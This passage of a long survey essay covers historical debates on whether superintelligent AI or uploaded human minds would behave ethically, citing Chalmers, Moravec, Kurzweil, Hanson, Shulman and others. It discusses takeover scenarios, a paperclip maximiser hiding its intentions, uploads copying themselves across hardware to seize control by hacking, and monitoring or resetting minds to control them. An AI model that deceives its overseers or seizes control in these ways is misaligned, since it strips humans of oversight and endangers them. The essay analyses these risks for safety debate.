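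This is a more careful form of the young Yudkowsky's view, and Chalmers described several ways it could fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a clever engineer or machine could lack. Intelligence might also affect a mind's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but said he could not be certain. He also observed that people who write about AI values usually assume a machine whose goals are separate from its reasoning. Such machines are possible, but it isn't obvious that every AI will be like that, or that humans are.

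If Kant was right, a superintelligence might reject the values its makers gave it because it found them irrational. People trying to make an AI safe would then have less control over the result, and would have to hope that the values it chose instead were better, and also better for them.

Chalmers thought supermoral machines would presumably be benign, but he also drew a distinction that makes this less certain, between what is good for a particular person and the people they care about and what is good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing all humans with other minds would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but there is a case that it would be good in the second if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. An AI might also value humans only because it values all conscious or intelligent life, and Chalmers thought that human survival would then be "at best unclear".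 A perfectly moral superintelligence might let humans live because killing them is wrong, or it might give their resources to minds that could do more with them, depending on which moral theory is true.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a different objection in 2016, when he replied to a list of claims in which Yudkowsky had written that "AIs are not automatically nice". Caplan agreed, but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. To reach an alarming conclusion, he thought, Yudkowsky would need the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found even that plausible, though only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. He is right that Hume's view doesn't make disaster likely. It removes one reason for confidence, and the size of the danger then depends on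 how hard it is to give an AI good values and how much power it gets. (Caplan also accepted that a paperclip maximiser would have reason to kill people and hide its intentions, which makes it odd that he expected dangerous AIs only from governments.)

### Robots as humanity's children

Moravec welcomed intelligent machines because he regarded them as humanity's offspring, a reason that didn't depend on moral truth. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about ten years. The first, from 2000, would have the abilities of a reptile, and the fourth, in the 2030s, would reason like a human and design its own successors. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or, seen another way, transformed itself into something new. Parents generally hope their children will outlive and surpass them, and don't consider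 it a tragedy if the children live differently. Moravec thought people could feel the same about machines that carried on human culture without human genes.

The young Yudkowsky (1999) took a similar view of humanity's purpose. He wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

Moravec expected that robots would at first take most jobs, and that governments would tax robot-run companies to pay pensions to biological humans. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age towards birth, until the pensions supported nearly everybody. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

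Moravec thought that by about 2050, keeping this arrangement going would take a good deal of effort. Only humans would have the vote, and their main job as voters would be to protect their pensions. They would require every company to carry an elaborate version of Asimov's laws in its software, perhaps including all of corporate law. Law-abiding companies would have a built-in duty to act together against any that broke the rules. Properly adjusted, these machines would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". So on Earth, at least, Moravec expected robots to be good because people would deliberately build obedience into them, and he was confident that they could.

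Moravec (1993) noticed one weakness in this arrangement. In *The Age of Robots*, a longer version of the same forecast, he predicted that companies competing for human customers would learn to manipulate them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Companies that could steer voters' opinions might not stay under the voters' control for long.

Any human who wanted to become much more than human would have to leave Earth. They would give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth, and receive enough money to set up home in space. There they would join companies whose parent firms had failed, and both groups would redesign themselves as they pleased. Moravec called them all "Exes". The companies' built-in laws would gradually lose their hold, since no human voters would be nearby to update them. Other minds would probably eat Exes that failed to keep up with their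 neighbours, and use their matter and their useful thoughts. Moravec expected that after 2100 this might become the routine fate of people who left Earth too late, though a few might escape.

Moravec (1992) suggested in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that uploading would not save humans either. He imagined uploaded people competing for computer time with AIs that had never had bodies. He compared the human mind, which needs a simulated body to stay sane, to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To earn a living, uploads would cut down the simulated body and then replace parts of their own thinking with programs bought from the AIs. The resulting mind might think with wonderful clarity, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

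Moravec therefore expected a good outcome for humans who stayed on Earth, at least while their pensions and protection lasted. Little that was human would survive beyond Earth, so the outcome there was good only if one valued the continued growth of intelligence. In a 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson quoted with approval Moravec's explanation of why this shouldn't trouble us. Moravec argued that anything that survives long enough must keep changing to meet new competitors, in directions it doesn't choose, until nothing of the original remains. An immortal person would end up in much the same condition as a robot, so "it makes no ultimate difference" whether machines continue our heritage alone or together with copies of ourselves.

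Competition may shape every mind in the very distant future, regardless of where it started, but most people also care about the next hundred years, including whether they and their children survive. The argument also makes it harder to think of machines as children, since it would make a paperclip maker that competes well as worthy an heir as Moravec's robots. Human children also inherit much more than culture, including a capacity for affection that a designed AI would lack unless somebody put it there.

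Hanson returned to the idea in later essays, arguing that people should think of AIs as descendants and that much of the fear of AI is really a fear of change. Medieval farmers would probably dislike many of their living descendants' values, and we may dislike our own descendants' values even if no one ever builds an AI. This is a good reply to people who want the future to keep today's values forever, but a weaker one to those who fear that machines will kill the present generation, because the medieval farmers' descendants didn't kill them. It also doesn't help much with a paperclip maker, which differs from us far more than a great-grandchild does. The idea still has supporters, and Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* suggests that people could identify with a next generation made of silicon instead of carbon.

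### People would become the machines

Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the Singularity, expected people to merge with intelligent machines rather than hand the future over to them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that these machines would emerge from thousands of companies and laboratories working to meet human needs, rather than come from outside, and that people would gradually take them into their bodies and brains. *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a sceptical blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarises the 2005 book as predicting that by about 2045 people will transcend biology and upload their brains. There would then be no separate group of machines whose attitude to humans people had to worry about.

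The forecast depends on steady exponential growth. Kurzweil explained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that measures such as computing power grow by a constant factor each year, and that the rate of growth itself rises. Suppose somebody adds a computer to their brain that does one per cent as much thinking as the brain, and its power doubles every year. After seven years the computer does more of the thinking than the brain, and after ten it does about ten times as much. The idea is attractive because the person would notice no sudden break.

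But this argument has a weakness. By the same sum, more than nine tenths of this person's thinking happens in the machine after ten years, so what they want may depend largely on how the machine works. If its designers gave it poor goals, putting it inside someone's head would not improve them. Kurzweil answered in 2005 that no technical safeguard would hold against something more intelligent than its makers. He thought the best protection was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, because the machines would reflect the society that produced them. A system that learns from people might well pick up their values, but a tolerant society can still produce a tool with the wrong goal, as in the example of the traffic controller that runs over pedestrians.

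Timing is a bigger problem, because merging protects people only if it happens before, or at the same time as, a separate superintelligence arrives. Chalmers considered four places humans might have in a world with much smarter machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, for reasons of self-interest. He thought people might reach it by improving human brains until they became the first superhuman minds, or later, with help from AIs designed to value human enhancement. The second route works only if somebody has already solved the problem of giving an AI good values, so it can't be a reason to ignore that problem. He also thought people would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely to match the machines, which recalls Moravec's image of a diver among dolphins.

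Of these optimists, Kurzweil most clearly meant that the future would be good for people now living. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated his forecast that humans would merge with machines. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted at the South by Southwest festival in 2024 that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived. He also answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years.

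### Decency would pay

The remaining argument relied on self-interest. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, made it in the essay "Ethics for Machines" (2000) and developed it in his book *Beyond AI* (2007). Hall thought humans had evolved a moral sense because creatures that cooperate and keep their promises do better than creatures that don't. He thought the same advantage should favour ethical machines, which might eventually become more moral than people. Hall still wanted builders to give machines a conscience, but he thought it would tend to last because it would help the machines succeed.

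A simple example from game theory shows how this could work. Two traders each gain 3 from every honest deal. A trader who cheats gains 5 once, but others find out, and from then on the cheater gains only 1 from each deal. Let d be how much the trader values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. Honesty is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so honesty is worth more whenever d is greater than one half. A patient trader who expects to live for a very long time will have a d close to one, and will be honest without caring about anybody else.

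Moravec made the same point about his Exes. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but superintelligences could remember the records of billions, so a cheat could never escape their reputation by moving away. He thought former companies would keep much of corporate law and former humans would stay decent, and he asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

But as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001, patience gives an AI a reason to cooperate only with parties that can help or hurt it. If humans can do neither, a patient AI has no more reason to cooperate with them than an impatient one, and may have less, because it gives more weight to the future benefits of any land it takes from them.

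In a 2009 argument that Chalmers cites, Hanson claimed that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. He reasoned that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If they robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next, so they might leave human property alone for their own safety, much as working people today don't seize retirees' savings. Chalmers answered that an AI far more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

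History gives Chalmers some support. Colonial powers took land from people all over the world, and slave-owning societies denied that some people could own anything, yet both strictly enforced contracts and property rights among their own citizens. Retired people have protections that humans might lack among AIs. They can vote, their children care about them, and everyone who works expects to retire one day. In Moravec's forecast, the Exes also have good reason to be trustworthy with one another, but people who leave Earth too late to keep up with them may routinely be eaten.

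## Why would a copied human mind be expected to behave ethically?

People who hoped the first superintelligence would be an upload didn't have to believe that intelligence makes a mind good, or that decency pays. They started from the fact that many humans already care about other people. A close enough copy of such a person's brain should care about others too, even if nobody who built the copy understands how caring works. This inheritance argument has three steps:

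1. Human values are too complicated for anyone to write down.
2. A faithful copy of a brain contains its owner's values, so nobody has to write them down.
3. People have long experience of judging one another, so they can choose somebody decent to copy.

Even a single human value is hard to write in code. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define it, and then define the words in the definition. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that this must continue until everything is expressed in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. He thought it was hopeless to write out all human goals this way. Even a nearly correct attempt might be of little use, and *Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares it to a phone number with one wrong digit.

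The guide also gives a reason for doubt, which is that the well-known failures, such as galaxies full of paperclips, show only that a few people thinking for a small part of their time didn't find a watertight definition. A thousand researchers might do better in a decade. Even if they couldn't, an AI might work out human values for itself if its designers told it how to look for them, a method Bostrom called "indirect normativity". Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists it among the book's four ways of giving an AI good motives. The others are to write the values down, to give the AI goals so modest that it leaves most of the world alone, and "augmentation", which means taking a creature that already has good motives and making it more intelligent. An upload is the obvious candidate for augmentation. But the difficulty of writing values down favours uploads only if indirect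 normativity and modest goals look unpromising as well.

Chalmers thought that "human-based AI", his term for both uploads and enhanced humans, would probably have the same basic values as the people it came from. Less basic values might change with circumstances. For example, an upload that wants to survive, as its original did, might care more about the welfare of uploads than the original had. It would also inherit human faults, including desires that people would rather not have, but Chalmers observed that these are "at least imperfections that we understand well". His first recommendation for handling the Singularity was "Human-based AI first (if possible)". His second, in case that wasn't possible, was to give human-friendly values to other kinds of AI.

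Another argument, made on LessWrong, was that uploading is close to all or nothing. The builders of a designed AI can make it clever without making it good, and if they are in a hurry they may be tempted to leave its values for later. An uploading team can't do this, because the same scan and simulation produce both the cleverness and the values. A copy that works at all should therefore have roughly the right motives. This is probably the best argument for uploads, since it doesn't rely on the builders being careful, but it assumes that a copying error bad enough to ruin somebody's conscience would also ruin their ability to think.

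In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the abstract for a 2011 conference talk, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote that existing knowledge of human psychology would help people decide, before the technology arrived, whom to copy. It would also help them design institutions that gave uploads a self-interested reason to behave well. Nobody could prepare in this way for a designed AI without knowing what sort of mind it would have.

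### What the insiders hoped for

The Singularity Institute's 2009 annual conference, the Singularity Summit in New York, had an associated workshop. According to Salamon, an informal poll found that the "vast majority" of the workshop's participants thought uploads would allow a safer start to the age of general AI. One participant recalled on LessWrong that almost everyone, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and all the institute's people, hoped for uploads first, and that the only dissenters were people who were building general AI but weren't working on making it Friendly. Other accounts, apparently of the same workshop, don't mention any dissent.

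This is good evidence of what the group wanted, but not of what they expected. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because most of the participants knew one another's arguments and the people who disagreed had the most experience building AI, although they also had the most to lose from a preference for something else. The agreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky adds some support, since they argued in public for years about how an intelligence explosion would go.

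One of the accounts adds that the wish came mainly from fear of a "hard takeoff", in which a designed AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can react, and had little to do with optimism about uploads. A participant who thought that designed AI would end in disaster nine times out of ten, and uploads five times out of ten, would vote for uploads. Somebody with the same opinion of uploads who put the risk from designed AI at one in ten would vote for designed AI. The poll therefore measured fear of designed AI at least as much as trust in human beings.

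In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Anders Sandberg (2011) wrote that most of his group's conclusions so far suggested that a Singularity driven by uploads would be "more survivable" than one driven by AI. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had concluded the opposite. He thought that designers might be able to control an AI's motives, but that nobody could control those of an unmodified human mind. Sandberg answered that only some possible motives are safe, that an AI is unlikely to get one of these by chance, and that getting one by design depends on what designers can predict.

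Loosemore was right that uploading gives up control. Supporters of uploading accepted this because they didn't believe designers would have much control anyway, and they preferred a familiar kind of mind to an unfamiliar one. If designers could reliably choose an AI's motives, they could give it better ones than any person has, and the case for uploads would be much weaker.

*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk that Salamon gave on behalf of herself and Shulman (transcript released by MIRI, 2014), made only a modest claim. She called uploads "a relatively known quantity" that would have our values and would care about our arrangement of atoms, "maybe", and showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder of what else humans do. She thought a world with uploads couldn't last, because uploaded researchers could design AI faster than biological ones and would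 sooner or later either build it or find some permanent way to stop. She considered human extinction, totalitarian rule, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion all stable outcomes, and thought that passing through a period of uploads would "probably" improve the odds of a good one.

Much of her case was that uploads could gain time to work on safety. The United States got the nuclear bomb about four years before anyone else. Suppose the leader in a race for advanced AI has a similar lead, reaches uploading first, and has enough hardware to run its uploads a thousand times faster than a human brain. The uploads would then have four thousand subjective years to work on safety before the next competitor arrived. At a hundred times human speed, they would still have four hundred.

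Running faster would also make the danger grow more slowly from the uploads' point of view. Yudkowsky joked that, as computers improve, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, which he called "Moore's Law of Mad Science". Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get faster. They would have a lot of time to think for each unit of computing power, and Salamon expected this to favour a deep understanding of AI over brute-force trial and error. Fast uploads could also monitor later, less human AIs, which biological people might be too slow to do.

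The claim that uploads would probably be safer depends on what people are like. Four thousand years helps only if the uploads are patient and well-meaning enough to spend it on safety. It would be a disaster if they preferred to use it to defeat their rivals.

### Fang and talon

Vinge had doubts about human nature. He had hoped that discussing intelligence amplification would reveal some clearly safer ways to reach the Singularity, but he ended up sure only that these approaches deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to see competition as deadly. He thought much of this attitude was out of date, because losers today can often copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. But a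 mind with a human core would still have it, so he suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge was writing about enhanced humans, but his objection applies equally to uploads. An upload would start with the selfishness and resentment that, on Yudkowsky's argument, a designed AI would lack. But it would also have affection, guilt and a sense of fairness. A designed AI would lack these too, so the absence of selfishness and resentment would not be enough to make it kind.

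Vinge wrote only that a newly built mind "might possibly" be much more benign, which can be true even if uploads are the safer choice. Nobody had real figures, but suppose that one designed AI in five would be kinder than any human and the other four would be indifferent, while three uploads in five would use great power decently. The best of the designed AIs would then be better than the best people, as Vinge suspected. But if humanity gets only one try, an upload is three times as likely to turn out well. Possible designed AIs vary much more than possible people do, so one can be hopeful about the best of them and still not want to pick one blindly.

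The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but they may not be. An indifferent AI would have no reason to make people suffer before killing them, but a cruel or vengeful upload might want to. A supporter of uploading on LessWrong conceded that a Singularity driven by uploads could, if it went wrong, cause more suffering than a badly designed AI. Anyone who thinks endless torture is far worse than extinction should therefore worry about even a small chance of uploading the wrong person.

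Power can corrupt even people who aren't cruel. Many rulers have started with good intentions and then used their position to enrich their friends and get rid of their critics. Natural selection may well have favoured ancestors who took such opportunities. According to the inheritance argument, the great advantage of people is that we know what they are like, but this knowledge comes almost entirely from people living among rough equals, restrained by police, neighbours and elections. Nobody has ever been a thousand times faster than everybody else. If a weak AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with great power, then a person's good behaviour is poor evidence too.

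This objection weakens the inheritance argument considerably, but it doesn't make an upload as worrying as a paperclip maker. Most dictators, even many terrible ones, have wanted some people to live and be happy, if only their families and supporters. A world run by an ordinary selfish person might be unjust for a very long time, but humans could still survive in it. Many people at the 2009 workshop were comparing that outcome with extinction, and by that standard it could count as a success.

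### Whom to upload first

If the first upload might become the most powerful mind on Earth, it matters a great deal who is uploaded. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compared the choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have". They assumed that the copy would at first be indistinguishable from the original and would inevitably become superintelligent. They looked for lessons in how people have filled other unusual jobs.

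They rejected a popular election, which they thought might do for a president, whose power has some checks on it. They preferred the qualities that a legal scholar had listed for US Supreme Court judges: competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom. They borrowed the idea of a long training period from NASA's selection of its first astronauts, so that the researchers could get to know the candidates and the candidates would have time to change their minds. They also wanted to exclude members of the uploading team and their relatives, following the Human Genome Project, which barred laboratory staff from donating DNA because they might feel pressured to do so.

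Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is cheerful, charitable, averse to conflict and good with people. Psychologists have sorted human values into ten broad types, and the researchers want someone who cares a lot about the welfare of others and of people in general, and less about power or tradition. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Applicants would first send in an essay and their medical details. Those who remained would take personality tests, which the researchers would make rather long and tedious to put off the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford.

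The live-in stage is sensible, because a questionnaire is easier to fake than months of daily life. The tedious tests might backfire, because the applicants most willing to sit through them may be the ones who most want the form of immortality and possibly enormous power that the successful candidate can expect. Excluding everyone with a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder is also a crude way to find trustworthy people, since many people who abuse power have never had a diagnosis.

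Even a very good test would leave a fair amount of risk. Imagine a thousand applicants, half of whom would abuse unlimited power, and a test that rejects 90 per cent of that half and 10 per cent of the others. Five hundred people would pass, and 50 of them, or one in ten, would abuse their power. That is far better than choosing at random, but it is a lot of risk to take with everyone's future. The researchers also couldn't measure how accurate their test was, because they would have no group of people with unlimited power to try it on.

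One answer is to upload several people at once so that they can monitor one another. Feygin and colleagues preferred a team of AI safety researchers, who would start by developing safeguards for humanity and could deal with a member who went wrong. A proposal on LessWrong was to upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people, so that if some turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could stop them. Its supporters added that ordinary people understand the danger of giving power to a sociopath, but few could judge whether an AI's goal system is sound. They therefore expected the public to be better at noticing inadequate safeguards for uploads than for an AI.

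Uploading a group is much safer than uploading one person if the majority can restrain a minority, but much more dangerous if any one member can seize control alone. In a group of ten people who passed the imaginary test above, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, but only about a one in seven thousand chance that most are. Salamon and Shulman gave a reason to fear that one member could seize control. A single upload could copy itself across a large amount of hardware, and the resulting clan might take over by outcompeting everyone or by hacking. The other members would have to prevent this kind of copying before they could rely on their numbers.

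The calculation also assumes that the candidates' faults are independent. A group protects well against a rare fault, such as sociopathy, because most members won't have it, but much less well against a fault that nearly everyone has. If great power corrupts most people, a thousand uploads might agree that they deserve to run the world, with no majority left to object. A team chosen for avoiding conflict might also be slow to confront a colleague who was clearly scheming.

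How people treat the first upload could also affect its behaviour. Feygin and colleagues asked whether an upload would be bound by a contract its original had signed, and whether it would be ethical to end the program if the upload lost interest in the work. A designed AI might not object to endless work or to being switched off, but a copy of a person probably would. Somebody who was kind and loyal when scanned might not stay loyal to an institution that treats them as laboratory equipment.

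### What if the copy is faulty?

The argument so far assumes that the copy is accurate. Hanson warned in 1994 that some early brain models might be nearly right and still fail. A small mistake could matter more for character than for intelligence. Some people with damage to the front of the brain still reason and remember well, but become impulsive or stop caring how others feel. Commenters on *Superintelligence 14* used such cases to argue against uploading. One worried that small errors in a simulation would add up, and that enlarging the mind afterwards might have effects like those of a brain tumour. Another thought an engineered AI that had been tested for years might be a safer starting point, because its makers could trace where its values came from.

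These cases are the best evidence against the idea that a copy which works at all will have roughly the right motives. They show that a human brain can be intelligent without having a conscience, so a faulty upload might be clever, articulate and callous. The usual reply on LessWrong was that uploading teams would face some temptation to accept a slightly damaged copy so that they could finish sooner, but that teams designing an AI would be more tempted to accept a flawed one. That seems likely, because an uploading team can try to match the original person, and a team designing an AI has no comparable standard.

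The standard may be hard to use, however. In the procedure Hanson described, technicians take the brain apart to scan it, so they could not compare the copy with the living original. They would have to rely on earlier test results and the opinions of friends and family. Animal experiments would help find gross errors, but a simulated mouse that runs mazes correctly is little evidence that a simulated human will keep promises.

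Some teams might also not wait for a sound copy. A company with a copy that was rude and paranoid but wrote excellent software might well put it to work. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be "reassuring" if the first widely used uploads were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population, but the title allows for the possibility that they won't be.

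Uploads do have one advantage over biological people, since a team can save a copy and restart it from the same moment. Salamon and Shulman suggested that researchers could use this to test somebody repeatedly and then give them a narrow role in which their behaviour was predictable. A team could offer the same upload a bribe a hundred times, and the upload would meet each offer as if it were the first. Salamon compared the arrangement to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching, and she accepted that moral objections might rule it out. If uploads can suffer, each failed test may involve switching off a frightened or deranged person. The kind of people one would most want to upload might also refuse to take part.

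## Would an upload's values survive copying, speed and self-modification?

The inheritance argument is about an upload on the day it first runs. Even if the scan was accurate, the volunteer was kind and the tests found nothing wrong, people who hoped for uploads had to explain why a world full of them would still care about humans ten years later. Software is easy to copy, speed up and edit. Any of these changes could lead to value drift, a gradual change in what a mind or a population of minds cares about.

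### Selection among copies

In his 1994 article Hanson described a kind of drift that happens without anyone altering an upload. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone who will pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more lawyers like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If lawyers earn well above what an upload needs to live on, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from its wages. She agrees, and she and her copies keep agreeing to such offers until wages have fallen to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, and although there are now more lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of her.

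As an illustration, suppose that one of 1,000 uploads accepts low wages and its line of copies doubles every month, while the other 999 don't copy themselves. After ten months the line has 1,024 members, about half the population. After twenty it has more than a million, or 99.9 per cent. The example favours the low-wage upload, since it never runs out of hardware and its rivals do nothing. But if the rivals doubled every two months, the low-wage line would still reach half the population, after twenty months instead of ten.

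In this example, the 999 and the million copies all keep the values from the day of the scan. Perfect copying therefore doesn't stop selection from changing the population's mix of values. Hanson thought it would make selection stronger, because a copy starts with exactly the values of its original, while human children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents.

Selection acts on biological humans too, but slowly, because raising a generation takes decades. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who had averaged nine children per family for a century but are still a tiny minority. An upload's copy can start work at once. Lenders would speed up selection further by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected that if drugs or torture could make an upload's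 values more profitable, someone would try them, restarting the same upload until something worked. He didn't recommend this, and he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Hanson expected selection to favor, in the long run, uploads who did whatever brought their line the highest return, which might include some leisure, rather than the poorest or most fertile uploads possible. Those who copied themselves for fun would run out of money, and those who disliked copying would become a shrinking minority. The winners would also mind death less. Many people would refuse to be the copy that tries a venture that would pay very well but will probably fail, leaving that copy unable to pay for its hardware. Hanson expected the winners to mind such a death about as much as forgetting what happened at a party. He thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to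 change, even though children would be a poor investment.

An upload who loves work and doesn't fear deletion could still be fond of biological people, but spending money to help them would slow the growth of its wealth. Suppose two equally rich lines of uploads double their wealth every month, but one then gives away 5 per cent of what it has to help biological humans, so its wealth grows by a factor of 1.9 a month instead of 2. Its share of their combined wealth would fall from half to about 23 per cent after two years and about 4 per cent after five. A mere reluctance to hurt people costs less, so it could last much longer.

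Could laws prevent this? Hanson and Hughes argued about it on a mailing list in 2006. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. Hanson protested that he had been making a forecast and not describing a hope. Economists usually start with a lightly regulated market because it is the simplest case, he said, and he was open to regulation. (He did think it good to create more lives worth living, so the prospect of huge numbers of poor uploads troubled him less than it troubled Hughes.)

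Hughes answered that a society can change what it selects for. It could limit the working week to fifty hours, ban drugs that make workers loyal, and require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their processor time on their own enrichment. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce such rules. If the hardware for one upload cost $1 a year and the legal wage were $100, a business with 10,000 employees would have a wage bill of $1 million. Its owner could instead make 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would not report him. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would take some form of global government.

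Hanson's example shows that people would be very tempted to evade a law, but a law can slow selection even if many people break it. Whether slower selection is enough depends on how long the values have to last.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson later worked out the scenario in much more detail. In his Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested that firms would copy the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and that perhaps 300 people would be the originals of most of the trillions of uploads. Most uploads would then inherit the values of these unusually hard workers, even before the copies began to compete.

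Hanson's book *The Age of Em* followed in 2016. "Em" is his word for an emulated person. In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explained that the age lasts only one or two calendar years, though fast ems live through thousands of years in that time. In Hanson's scenario, biological people get rich from their investments, and he hoped that the rule of law would protect them.

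A value can survive copying without doing its owner much good, as in one working arrangement that Alexander described. An em spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. The copies all remember a life of leisure, so they are cheerful and work hard, and at any moment 99.9 per cent of the ems are at work. The ems value holidays as much as the original person did, but almost none of them will have another holiday.

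Hanson asked readers who disliked this world to consider it from the point of view of the people living in it, who would mostly enjoy their lives. Alexander accepted that our world would shock earlier generations just as much, but he thought a person could know that their values were provincial and still defend them. In the LessWrong discussion *how safe are uploads*, a participant who found Hanson's economics convincing wrote that uploads would quickly lead to an "extremely grim Malthusian equilibrium", in which the population grows until its members can barely support themselves. They noted that Hanson would not call it grim. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raised a more basic doubt, that uploads might have different emotions from ours or no consciousness.

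Inheritance mattered because it would give uploads the concerns of people now living. Hanson may be right that most ems would be content, but they might not share those concerns.

Alexander also thought that Hanson had underestimated how much employers would interfere with ems' minds. Hanson's book allows for small "tweaks", such as one that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander expected employers to add a permanent dose of something like a stimulant, without the bodily side effects, and to take control of workers' reward centres. An em controlled this way might never want to think about anything except its present task. Alexander saw little difference between such a world and an economy of machines trading with one another after all the people had gone. Employers would probably leave workers in some jobs alone, because a person who can think only about the present task may be bad at noticing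 that it is the wrong one, but they would have no such reason to spare workers in routine jobs.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied similar reasoning to groups. He defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive. The reason to form one is partly economic. People work much better when fresh than when tired or bored, so a firm could save an upload at its best, run a copy for an hour's task, delete it and start another. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. An upload that feared deletion would try to escape, and in a fiercely competitive market it could soon be unable to afford its hardware.

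Some people might agree to live like this. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He added that a soldier willing to die for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her plans and commitments. People who say in a survey that the person survives might still refuse to be deleted every evening, but selection needs only a few suitable people to start with. An upload who cares only about her own future selves would also have a motive to make them loyal to one another, because if she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

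Shulman used a hypothetical war to show how alarming such a group could be. Either of two countries could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That risk would give ordinary people a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism might regard the losses as normal, because it could replace its lost members from saved copies once it had captured or built new hardware. Nuclear deterrence, which depends on both sides fearing death, might then fail.

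The same willingness to accept deletion could stop values from drifting. A government could test one upload thoroughly, staff its police with copies of it, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before new experiences changed its loyalties. Shulman thought such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Two countries that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams and regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they couldn't take military secrets home. A group of superorganisms might use such steps to form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single power able to govern the whole world, which could end the competition between uploads.

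But by then competition might have produced uploads with quite inhuman values. Shulman therefore wanted people to select, test and train the earliest uploads carefully, so that whichever group won would have started with decent values. He thought that superorganisms made a singleton with bad values more likely and endless competition less likely. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

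An upload that is reset to the same state every evening never learns anything. To keep up with changes in its work, a group has to train its members further and save new versions. Each new version is another chance for values to change. Hanson also objected, in his reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, that copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge into one mind again. A group that keeps only one version will be less inventive, and may be much worse at each job than a specialist would be.

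Hanson also thought that uploads could get most of the gains from cooperation through property, contracts and trade. For example, an upload could agree before it was created that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. In nature and in business, small groups often share values closely and large groups seldom do, so he expected superorganisms to be at most somewhat larger than today's organisations. This is a sensible first guess, but his examples are animals and employees, which can't be restored to an earlier mental state as uploads could. Hanson suspected that making people still more loyal would make them somewhat less mentally agile, but neither he nor Shulman had a way to measure how much.

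### Would uploads turn on humans?

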